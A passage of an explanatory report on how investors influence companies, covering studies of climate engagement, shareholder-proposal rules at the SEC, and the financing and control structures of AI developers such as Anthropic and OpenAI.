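The two groups also explained their answers differently. Investors mostly described what the companies in the fund do, while academics mostly described whether buying the fund would change a company's financing costs and behaviour. The researchers then told a random group of investors that the academics doubted the green fund's effect. Most of these investors still preferred the green fund, but they would pay an average annual fee of 47 basis points for it, compared with 61 among investors who were not told. So some investors care about impact but overestimate it.

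### Why a taste for clean holdings aims pressure badly

If clients pay nearly the same for a small benefit as for a large one, a fund manager has little reason to provide the large one. Suppose it costs €5 to save a ton of carbon. A manager who saves half a ton spends €2.50 and can charge €42, for a profit of €39.50. A manager who saves five tons spends €25 and can charge €49, for a profit of €24.

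The same taste may help explain why the sustainable funds that Hartzmark and Shue studied favoured insurers over companies with more emissions to cut. *Sustainability Preferences of Index Fund Investors* (2025) found a similar preference in an experiment where real index fund investors chose between hypothetical funds. On average, they would pay for sustainability, but how sustainable a fund was made no difference to them, and they preferred excluding companies to other approaches.

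Such clients might pay for a fund that owns no AI developers. They might pay less for one that keeps shares in a careless developer and votes for outside testing of the developer's models, because they would still own part of a company they disapprove of. Yet Broccardo and colleagues' model suggests that voting would often achieve more than avoiding the shares.

An investor's preference for clean holdings can make a threat to sell more credible. An investor who cares only about consequences may keep their shares because they see that selling a few will change nothing. Someone who dislikes owning the company will sell anyway, and may buy the shares back once the company reforms. Such investors could therefore help a campaign if someone else sets a standard that targets the right conduct.

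### A letter to 300 companies

Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, tested pressure on companies. They worked with an index provider, a firm that designs the lists of shares that index funds follow. The provider's climate indices were due to drop companies without a "science-based" emissions target, meaning one that the independent Science Based Targets initiative had checked against the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The rules were public, but companies may not have known about them.

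The researchers identified 1,227 companies in the indices that had neither set such a target nor committed to one, leaving out those on the list of Climate Action 100+, which was already asking them to set climate targets. They chose 300 at random, in proportion to the number in each country. In February 2022 the index provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each chosen company's board, explained the rules and asked the company to commit to setting a target by the end of the year. The other 927 companies were subject to the same rules but received no letter.

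The researchers checked the initiative's public register a year later:

| Status after one year | 300 companies that received a letter | 927 that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committed to set a target | 51 (17.0%) | 104 (11.2%) |
| Had a verified target | 12 (4.0%) | 42 (4.5%) |
| Either of these | 63 (21.0%) | 146 (15.7%) |

The difference of 5.3 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036) and amounts to about 16 additional companies, or one for every 19 letters. Heeb and Kölbel estimate that the letter raised the probability of a commitment by a third, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 6% to 64%.

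The main strength of this result is that companies were randomly assigned to receive the letter, so the index provider could not choose ones it knew were about to do what the letter asked. In records of ordinary engagement, an asset manager may ask for something it knows a company is about to do and then take credit for it.

However, the whole effect in the first year came from promises. A company makes a commitment when it pledges in writing to develop a target and submit it for checking within 24 months. This requires little at first, though the initiative publicly lists companies that miss the deadline. Companies that had received the letter were no more likely to have verified targets. That is not surprising after only a year, because developing a target and having it checked takes time.

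*Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024, since updated with later results) reports that the letter's effect on commitments and targets was 6.4 percentage points within two years, and that the letter reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. If the emissions result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that a simple request can change what companies do as well as what they promise.

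An effect of 18% is surprisingly large, though. Suppose it is an average across the companies that received the letter. Even if the additional 6.4% of companies had all cut their emissions to zero, the average would have fallen by only 6.4%. So either the letter also affected companies that would have set a target anyway or that never set one, or chance or changes in reporting account for part of the result. Some companies may also have sold dirty plants instead of cleaning them up.

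The threat of exclusion probably cost companies little. Exchange-traded funds that directly followed the provider's climate indices held only just over $100 million. Institutions with several trillion dollars had licensed the indices, but the researchers did not know how much of that money followed them. Kölbel and Heeb also found no effect on companies' value. A chair may have responded because a chief executive had written personally, because the request was easy to grant, or because other index providers had similar rules. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, and it tested neither a letter without a threat nor a request for something expensive.

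A second experiment involved a request to companies that was not backed by an exclusion rule. Its registration, *Engagement Experiment* (2024) by Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, describes a plan for a minority shareholder to email 28 of 56 large companies, chosen at random, and ask each to set up a board committee on environmental and social issues. The registry contains no results. The study was probably too small and too short to detect a modest effect, since an effect of 5 percentage points would be only one or two of the 28 companies, and the companies had less than seven weeks to respond.

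### AI harms remain untested

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether investors would accept a lower return or a higher fee to avoid harm from AI. It also appears that no one has randomly assigned AI developers to receive investor requests about safety.

JUST Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on issues the public cares about, reports that most investors it surveyed think companies should devote more than 5% of their total AI spending to safety. Its spring 2026 survey of institutional investors found that 94% considered AI a net positive, up from about 80% the previous autumn (JUST Capital, 2026). These views are compatible, but respondents did not have to give up any money to express them.

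Such answers can also change quickly. In the Hoover Institution's *2025 Survey of Investors, Retirement Savings, and ESG* (2025), 38% of young American investors said they were willing to lose money to support social change, down from 80% in 2022. If a developer expected investors' concern about AI to fade as quickly, it would have little reason to make a costly change to satisfy them.

Researchers could adapt the Dutch experiment to AI by offering funds that pay for different amounts of safety testing, but harm from AI has no common unit of measurement, whereas emissions can be measured in tons of carbon. Repeating the letter experiment would be harder because few companies develop the most capable models. If researchers wrote to 15 of 30 developers and the letter worked as well as it did for climate targets, they could expect less than one additional commitment.

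## What votes and private engagement by shareholders achieved

Heeb and Kölbel tested a letter from an index provider that could only threaten to drop companies from its indices. Shareholders can also vote on resolutions and board members, and managers know this when an investor asks for a private meeting.

### How a proposal gets to a vote

Few shareholders attend a company's annual meeting. Most vote beforehand on a form the company sends with its proxy statement, which describes everything on the ballot, so a resolution missing from those papers has little chance of passing. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include shareholder proposals that meet certain conditions. *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) traces the rule back to 1942.

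A shareholder can file one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting after holding $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The company may exclude the proposal if it concerns ordinary business, such as how to manage staff, or if the company has already done most of what the shareholder is asking for. It can also exclude a repeat of a recent proposal that won less than 5% of the vote after one attempt or less than 25% after three.

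A company that wants to exclude a shareholder's proposal must notify the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, as Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) explains. For decades, companies also asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, an informal assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement. The staff therefore judged these disputes, and a small shareholder could contest an exclusion without going to court.

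Most shareholder proposals are advisory, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously, as Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*. If a board ignores a majority vote, investors may vote against its members the following year. Many companies prefer to bargain, and the shareholder withdraws the proposal in return for a promise. Voting records therefore omit some of the most effective proposals.

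In an ordinary director election, the board nominates one candidate for each seat, and shareholders can only support or oppose them. Many large companies require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, but the board can usually refuse. *Proxy Season Early Review* (Morrison, 2026) reports that directors won an average of about 96% of votes in 2026, so even a modest protest stands out. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) describes how BlackRock opposed two ExxonMobil directors in 2017 because the company did not let its directors discuss climate strategy with shareholders. ExxonMobil then allowed such meetings.

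An investor who wants new directors has to nominate rival candidates and pay for a campaign. The candidates with the most votes win the seats, even if the board opposes them.

### One asset manager's record of private requests

Most engagement happens in private, so researchers depend on investors for the data. *Active Ownership* (2012), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, uses a large asset manager's records of its letters, calls and meetings with companies. The manager recorded a "milestone" when a company made the improvement it wanted.

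*Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), a summary of the final paper, covers 2,152 sequences of contacts between an investment manager and 613 American companies from 1999 to 2009. It reports that 18% succeeded. The rate was 24% for corporate governance and 13% for environmental and social issues, which also took more contacts. Success took about a year and a half on average, and was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect and could afford the change, and when the manager worked with other investors.

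These figures do not measure how many companies would have made the change anyway. In Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, 15.7% of the companies that received no letter adopted or promised a climate target within a year. The asset manager asked for different things, but without a comparison group, its 13% success rate could come entirely from companies that were already about to act.

The manager was also not always the only one pressing a company to change. Dimson and colleagues describe a well-known technology company that the manager contacted three times about environmental issues. The manager recorded a milestone after the company adopted a plan to take back and recycle its products, but Greenpeace had demanded greener conduct before the manager's first contact.

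Shares in companies that agreed to a request beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1% over the following year, while unsuccessful requests had no effect on the share price. The changes may have been good for business, or companies with improving prospects may have found it easier to agree. Either way, the record provides little evidence about requests that would cost a company a lot of money.

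### Do emissions fall when the owners change?

Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues looked at how much of each company BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned, rather than following individual requests. These three index managers seldom sell their shares in a company they dislike, but they do meet its executives. BlackRock spoke with 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019. The three managers were more likely to contact companies with high emissions.

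Using data from 2005 to 2018, Ormazabal and colleagues found that when the three managers' combined stake in a large company rose by about two percentage points, its emissions were later about 2% to 7% lower across their main estimates. The link appeared only once the stake passed 3% to 4%, and it grew stronger as each manager made more public commitments on the environment. They found no link among companies too small for the MSCI World index.

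The researchers tested whether the index managers had simply gained larger stakes in companies that were becoming cleaner for other reasons. They compared companies near the boundary between two indices, the Russell 1000 for the largest American companies and the Russell 2000 for the next 2,000. A company just below the boundary is among the largest in its index, so it gets much more index fund money than a nearly identical company just above it, which is among the smallest in its index. In this comparison, each extra percentage point of ownership lowered emissions by 5% to 7%.

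That result is hard to reconcile with the main one, because companies near the boundary are mostly too small for the MSCI World, and the researchers had found no link among companies outside that index. The emissions data also include the kind of vendor estimates that Aswani and colleagues criticised. Ormazabal and colleagues say that their evidence does not demonstrate cause. Even if the link were causal, it was strongest when the three managers were promising to press companies on climate, and they have since retreated from those promises.

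Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) address the selection problem better in *Influence without Activism*, which studies 29 state pension funds and treats those under Democratic control as green. A state election can change who runs a fund, and strong returns on its private equity or property can lead it to buy more shares to restore its planned mix of assets. Neither has much to do with the plans of a particular power company in another state.

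When green pension funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions from its plants fell by about 3% over four years. Larger stakes held by Republican-controlled funds had no such effect. Larger green stakes did not lead to more shareholder proposals, higher support for them or more votes against directors, but the fall in emissions was greater for funds that talked to management directly.

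The finding is surprising because green pension funds owned only about 0.9% of the average company. It also seems to conflict with Heath and colleagues' finding that extra ownership by ESG funds changed nothing. Pension funds may have more influence because they hold shares for decades, but Kahn and colleagues do not observe what managers were thinking. At companies with power plants, emissions fell mainly because the plants produced less electricity. If other companies' plants replaced that electricity, total emissions fell by less than 3%.

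### New York City's campaign

New York City's pension funds started a much more forceful campaign, the Boardroom Accountability Project, in November 2014. They filed proposals at many companies at once, asking for "proxy access", the right of long-term shareholders to put their own director candidates on the company's ballot. The funds chose some companies over climate change, and others over a lack of board diversity or excessive executive pay.

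Two very large Californian pension funds supported the campaign, and together the three systems managed over $650 billion. Their proposals won nearly twice as much support as other shareholders' proposals at the same companies. Many companies gave in before a vote, and nearly 90% of the proposals eventually became part of company bylaws.

In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026) studied the plants of companies targeted over climate change, the subject of 62 of the campaign's 181 demands. They paired each company with a similar one in the same broad industry that the campaign had not targeted, then compared the toxic chemicals their plants released in the three years before and after.

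Releases relative to sales fell by about 15% more at the targeted companies than at the matched companies. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and production did not change. Targeted companies modified equipment, trained workers to reduce waste and, at power plants, spent more on pollution controls. Their profitability fell by 3.3 percentage points compared with the matched companies. Their shares also did worse than expected after the pension funds publicly asked other investors for support.

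The pension funds' campaign provides stronger evidence of influence than the asset manager's file. The funds chose climate targets largely from a list of the companies with the biggest reserves of coal, oil and gas, not by guessing which managers were ready to cooperate. Companies targeted over diversity or pay did not reduce their pollution, so general attention from the campaign is unlikely to explain why the climate targets did.

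There are still reasons to doubt the study's findings. Oil prices collapsed just as the campaign began, which probably hurt companies with large reserves more than others in the same broad industry. That could explain some of the fall in profits, but it less obviously explains why plants became cleaner while their output stayed the same. The study also found that fine particles in the air within two miles of the plants fell by almost 30%. Such a large drop is hard to attribute to the plants alone, because traffic and many other sources also produce these particles.

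The campaign was about carbon reserves and its proposals were about nominating directors, so it is also odd that it reduced toxic chemicals. Naaraayanan and colleagues argue that boards saw a credible threat and responded to the environmental complaint behind it. They do not claim that the same pressure would work on companies chosen at random.

### The contest at ExxonMobil

In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning only about 0.02% of the company, a stake worth around $40 million. It argued that ExxonMobil had invested badly and had no convincing plan for a world that used less oil, and that its board lacked experience from elsewhere in the energy industry. Knowledge at Wharton describes the campaign's aim as "repositioning ExxonMobil for long-term value creation", which investors could support whether or not they cared about the climate.

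The three winners joined a board of twelve. Gregory Goff had run a refining company, Kaisa Hietala had built up a renewable fuels business, and Alexander Karsner was a former US energy official.

ExxonMobil's plans for cleaner technology grew quickly after the vote. It had previously promised to spend $3 billion on lower-emission projects through 2025. In November 2021 it raised this to $15 billion through 2027, and two months later it set an ambition of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. By the end of 2024 it was planning to spend up to $30 billion between 2025 and 2030, but a year later it cut this to about $20 billion.

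ExxonMobil set no target for cutting emissions from customers burning its fuels, which make up most of its total emissions. In 2024 it bought the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, and its output rose from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.7 million in 2025. Pioneer was already producing much of the added oil before the purchase, so the increase overstates the effect on the climate, but ExxonMobil was clearly not planning for decline.

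The company also did not become more welcoming to shareholder proposals. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over their proposal that it cut emissions faster. It continued the case against Arjuna even after the investors withdrew the proposal.

The new directors may not deserve much credit for the climate plans either. No rival candidates had joined the board of Chevron, the other American oil giant, yet it tripled its planned low-carbon spending to $10 billion in September 2021 and announced a 2050 net-zero aspiration for its oil and gas production the following month. However, 61% of its shareholders had voted for a proposal to cut its customers' emissions. Both companies were responding to the same pressure from investors and governments, and both became keener on oil after prices rose in 2022.

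The contest therefore shows that a tiny shareholder can replace directors if big investors agree and no founder controls the votes, but not that the new directors will make the company give up profitable business. They held a quarter of the seats, owed their duties to the company and its shareholders, and had won with the votes of investors who mostly wanted better returns.

### Fewer proposals and less support

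Support for environmental proposals peaked in 2022, when 14 won a majority at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of nearly all sizeable American companies. Only two won a majority in 2024 and none did in 2025, according to Mondaq's *No Environmental Shareholder Resolutions Passed During 2025 Proxy Season* (2025). Average support fell from 18% to 10% in 2025. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that none passed in 2026 either, and that the number of proposals submitted on all subjects fell from 951 to about 789.

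The number of environmental and social proposals fell much faster than the number of other shareholder proposals. Morningstar (2026) counts 147 that reached a vote in the year to June 2026, down 39%. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) found that companies received 32% fewer, or 44% fewer excluding those from conservative groups, which usually oppose ESG. The firm attributes the drop to waning interest among institutions and pressure from federal and state officials, and doubts that the numbers will recover.

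Sources disagree about whether support is still falling. Morningstar and Alliance Advisors found that it stabilised in 2026, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026) reports a further decline. They may be counting different sets of proposals. For comparison, the Forum's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that proposals on all subjects at Russell 3000 companies averaged 24% support in the first half of 2026, and that 30 won a majority.

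### The SEC stops refereeing

The SEC began making it easier for companies to leave shareholder proposals off their ballots in early 2025, when its staff issued a new bulletin. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), this greatly increased the number left off that year. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving views on most exclusions. It made an exception for proposals that might be improper under state law but ended that exception in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

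Rule 14a-8 still applies, but a shareholder who thinks a company has broken it now has to sue or find another way to apply pressure. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five lawsuits over exclusions in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. New York City's pension funds sued AT&T after it excluded a proposal on workforce diversity data, and the two sides settled. *Shareholder Proposal Strategies Evolve as SEC Steps Back* (Morrison, 2026) describes other investors campaigning against directors or asking for other shareholders' votes at their own expense. A large pension fund can afford these methods much more easily than someone with $2,000 of shares.

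On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and has kept states and companies from developing their own rules. Under the proposal, whether companies must publish shareholders' proposals would depend on state law and company bylaws. No state currently requires it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, which also reports that more than a dozen state treasurers have objected.

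Investors could still present a resolution at the meeting itself. But the SEC also wants to give companies more freedom to cast absent shareholders' proxy votes against such resolutions, unless a shareholder opts out.

Texas is one example of what state rules might look like. Under a 2025 law, a listed company incorporated in Texas can opt into much stricter requirements for shareholder proposals if it has its head office there or lists its shares on a Texas stock exchange. To file a proposal, a shareholder must then have owned at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting stock for six months, and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Most of the small investors and religious groups that file social proposals could not meet these terms.

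If the SEC abolishes the rule, companies will also have less reason to bargain with investors in private. An investor who can put a proposal to a shareholder vote can offer to withdraw it in return for a change. Without that right, only investors with large stakes, or enough money to campaign against directors, would still have a credible threat.

### What trustees think the law allows

Pension trustees have a fiduciary duty to manage the money carefully and in the interests of the people whose pensions depend on it, but they disagree about what this duty allows. New York City's pension officials told Naaraayanan and colleagues that they need a reasonable basis to divest. The officials hired an outside consultant to establish one before selling their shares in gun manufacturers. This requirement makes them more likely to keep a company's shares and press it to change.

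Florida is stricter. Under a 2023 law, its public pension funds may consider only financial factors when they invest or vote. Private employers face legal risk too. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's ESG aims influence their retirement plan, though he later awarded no damages.

Engagement is easiest to defend if it raises the company's own value, as it apparently did in the asset manager's file. New York's campaign is harder to justify this way, because profits at the targeted companies fell. Trustees can instead argue that the fund is a universal owner, so diversified that when one company harms others, the fund's other holdings lose value. Suppose a fund owns 0.3% of every listed company. If a safeguard costs one of them $100 million but saves the others $300 million, the fund loses $300,000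 on the first and gains $900,000 on the rest.

This argument applies only to harm that lowers the value of the portfolio. Trustees could use it to press an AI developer for better security if a failure might damage banks, hospitals and power companies that the fund also owns. It would give them much less reason to object to a chatbot that makes its users lonelier, because most of that harm would not reduce any company's profits.

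## Who finances and controls AI developers

An AI developer has a practical reason to listen to investors if it needs their money or they could outvote the people in charge. At the end of 2026, neither applies to most leading developers. Some pay for their data centres largely out of profits, and others have recently raised very large sums. At most leading developers, founders or a body with a social mission hold the deciding votes.

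The judgments about need in this table are rough, and they could change quickly if income from AI disappointed.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Need for new outside money | Who holds the deciding votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Profits, some borrowing | Low | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Profits, some borrowing | Low | Founder Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Profits | Low | Nobody; one vote per share |
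| Amazon | Profits, more borrowing | Moderate | Nobody; one vote per share |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Rockets, satellites, June 2026 listing | Low now, probably high later | Founder Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Customers, private rounds, November 2026 listing | Low now, probably high later | Seven co-founders and a trust |
| OpenAI | Customers, private rounds, suppliers | High | A nonprofit foundation |
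| Alibaba | Profits | Low | A partnership of executives |
| DeepSeek | At first, its founder's hedge fund | Unclear | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax | Private rounds; Hong Kong listings for the last two | High | Mostly founders and early backers |

In 2025 Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion in cash, and it spent $91 billion on buildings and equipment. Amazon's operations brought in about $140 billion, and it spent $128 billion and planned to spend around $200 billion in 2026. Amazon therefore depends more on lenders than Alphabet does, but many lenders want its business.

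Microsoft and Amazon are also the only American companies in the table without a controlling owner or body, so outside shareholders could in principle replace their directors, as they did at ExxonMobil. At Meta, Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so other shareholders can't replace directors or pass a resolution on chatbot safety without his support.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An investor who wants to avoid xAI because of its chatbot therefore has to avoid SpaceX's rocket business as well. SpaceX is headquartered and incorporated in Texas, so it can opt into the state's strict limits on shareholder proposals.

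Western investors have even less influence over Chinese developers. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised only about $0.6 billion when they listed in January 2026. Since January 2025, American rules have banned many new investments in Chinese AI developers or required investors to report them. American funds have little influence from threatening to withhold investments that are already banned, though they can still buy publicly traded shares.

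### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. For Anthropic, this benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its preliminary prospectus, divides ownership and control among five classes of stock:

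| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
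| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees as a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth trustee seat is empty.

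An index fund that buys 5% of the Class A shares gets about 2.5% of the general vote and no vote on the trust's four directors. Even if it persuaded every other outside shareholder to join it, the founders could defeat them with their single share. Issuing more stock does not dilute that share. The founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, keep it even if they give away most of their other holdings.

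Outside shareholders could win in one situation, when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share. That share is then voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock, so a majority of the Class A votes would prevail. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four.

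An ordinary shareholder therefore cannot force Anthropic to replace a director, adopt a safety policy or delay a model. One who bought at the listing cannot file even an advisory proposal until November 2027 at the earliest, and the SEC may have abolished Rule 14a-8 by then.

A shareholder who wants Anthropic to be safer could also sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, if she and her allies own 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock. But she would probably lose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve of it. Directors can therefore give up profit for safety, but shareholders can hardly force them to. Shareholders who want Anthropic to take more risks face the same obstacle.

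### Cash, commitments and market value

Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies paid another $26.0 billion for Class N shares at the same price of $83 a share. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. The money from the listing brings that to nearly $250 billion, less anything the company has spent since.

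Anthropic's commitments are much larger, at roughly $900 billion over many years by Zinner's estimate. Nearly all of this is for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) describes the later deals as impossible to cancel. Anthropic's cash would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, but about $650 billion would still have to come from customers or new financing.

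Whether customers can fund Anthropic depends on its growth. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that the company earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing power that quarter, compared with 68 cents a year earlier. Tangermann (2026) calls it nowhere near profitable in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. Mowshowitz disagrees because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He attributes an $80 billion accounting loss, which used no cash, to the rising value of notes that converted into shares.

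If investors with a tenth of all wealth had refused to buy shares in Anthropic's listing, and van der Beck's estimate for ESG stocks applied to the company, the share price would have been about 7% lower. Anthropic would have raised about $8 billion less, equal to roughly six weeks of the payments due in its first year. With $131 billion in the bank, it probably would not have changed its plans.

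Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day. The valuation in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) uses a narrower share count than Dina's valuation of $1.6 trillion a day later, when the price had fallen to $88.91. Dina's figure is fully diluted, so it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) gives a closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, which is 46% above the offer price and implies a fully diluted value of about $2.2 trillion.

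When Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of its safety conduct. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates that they will buy about $6 billion worth. Anthropic receives no money from these purchases, but they could absorb a large sale by investors who object to the company.

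### How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled this arm and had no duty to make a profit for its investors, whose returns were capped. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft nevertheless committed up to $13 billion and received 49% of the profit-making arm.

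On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of his removal only moments beforehand. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed privately for his return, as Fried and Reiter recount, but none of them could outvote the board.

Investors had other ways to press the board to reinstate Altman. On 19 November the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because Thrive had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Only one of the directors who had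 removed him kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Formal control gave OpenAI's directors little influence when they could not keep the staff. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was strong because the company had the money and computing power to employ almost all of them at once, which an ordinary shareholder could not have done.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all of the corporation's directors. The Foundation then owned 26% of the corporation, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, though later fundraising has changed these proportions. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two thirds of their votes, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements.

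On safety and security matters, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can also stop a model's release. These powers go further than those of Anthropic's trust, but the Foundation decides whether to use them.

### Investors with bargaining power

The investors who lead a private funding round can make their money conditional on changes to the company, as OpenAI's have done. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could have halved the amount if OpenAI had not become a more conventional company by the end of the year. Fried and Reiter think this condition was part of the reason OpenAI abandoned its cap on profits. OpenAI also wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The removal of the profit cap is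 probably the clearest case of investors changing how an AI developer governs itself, and they used their power to remove a limit on their own returns.

Before Anthropic listed, its private investors also had some say in board decisions. Certain decisions needed the approval of either an investor-appointed director or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57%, so they could not make those decisions alone. Such rights usually end when a company lists. The venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price, according to Dina. A Menlo partner said the firm's job was to return money to foundations and endowments. Those institutions could have set conditions when they chose which venture funds to back, but they have much less influence now that Anthropic can sell shares to anyone.

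Chip and cloud companies have more lasting influence because a developer can't train models without them. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, both without general voting rights. Their contracts matter more than their shares. Zinner says AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, which deals in private shares, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones.

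These suppliers have mostly used their position to secure customers. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which also kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. A supplier could instead make deliveries depend on outside safety testing, but it would risk losing sales to a competitor. Zinner notes that although suppliers have contractual rights, this does not show that they have used them to pressure Anthropic.

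Sovereign wealth funds have financed several developers. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested in xAI and agreed to build a large data centre with it in Saudi Arabia. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, but a company owned by an Abu Dhabi fund was the largest buyer. Anthropic itself later sought money from the Gulf. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in a leaked 2025 memo that this could give Gulf governments influence over the company. These funds have publicly pursued financial returns and domestic data centres rather than safer models.

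Lenders care mainly about repayment. In 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion, some of it at 12.5% interest, because it was losing money quickly. Meta raised money much more easily that October, when funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a $27 billion data centre venture in Louisiana. Meta leases the site and has promised to compensate investors if it leaves early and the buildings have lost too much value. Terms like these protect lenders even if Meta's models prove unsafe.

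Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, can influence a whole company because many bond investors rely on their ratings. Oracle borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and in July 2025 S&P and Moody's warned that they might downgrade it. In February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half from shares and similar securities, and promised to keep an investment-grade rating. The warnings probably affected how Oracle raised the money, but it continued to build the data centres.

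A rating agency might take safety into account if it expected an accident to leave a developer unable to repay its debts. This would affect a heavily indebted company much more than Alphabet, and would penalise only harm that the developer has to pay for.

### The Ben & Jerry's argument

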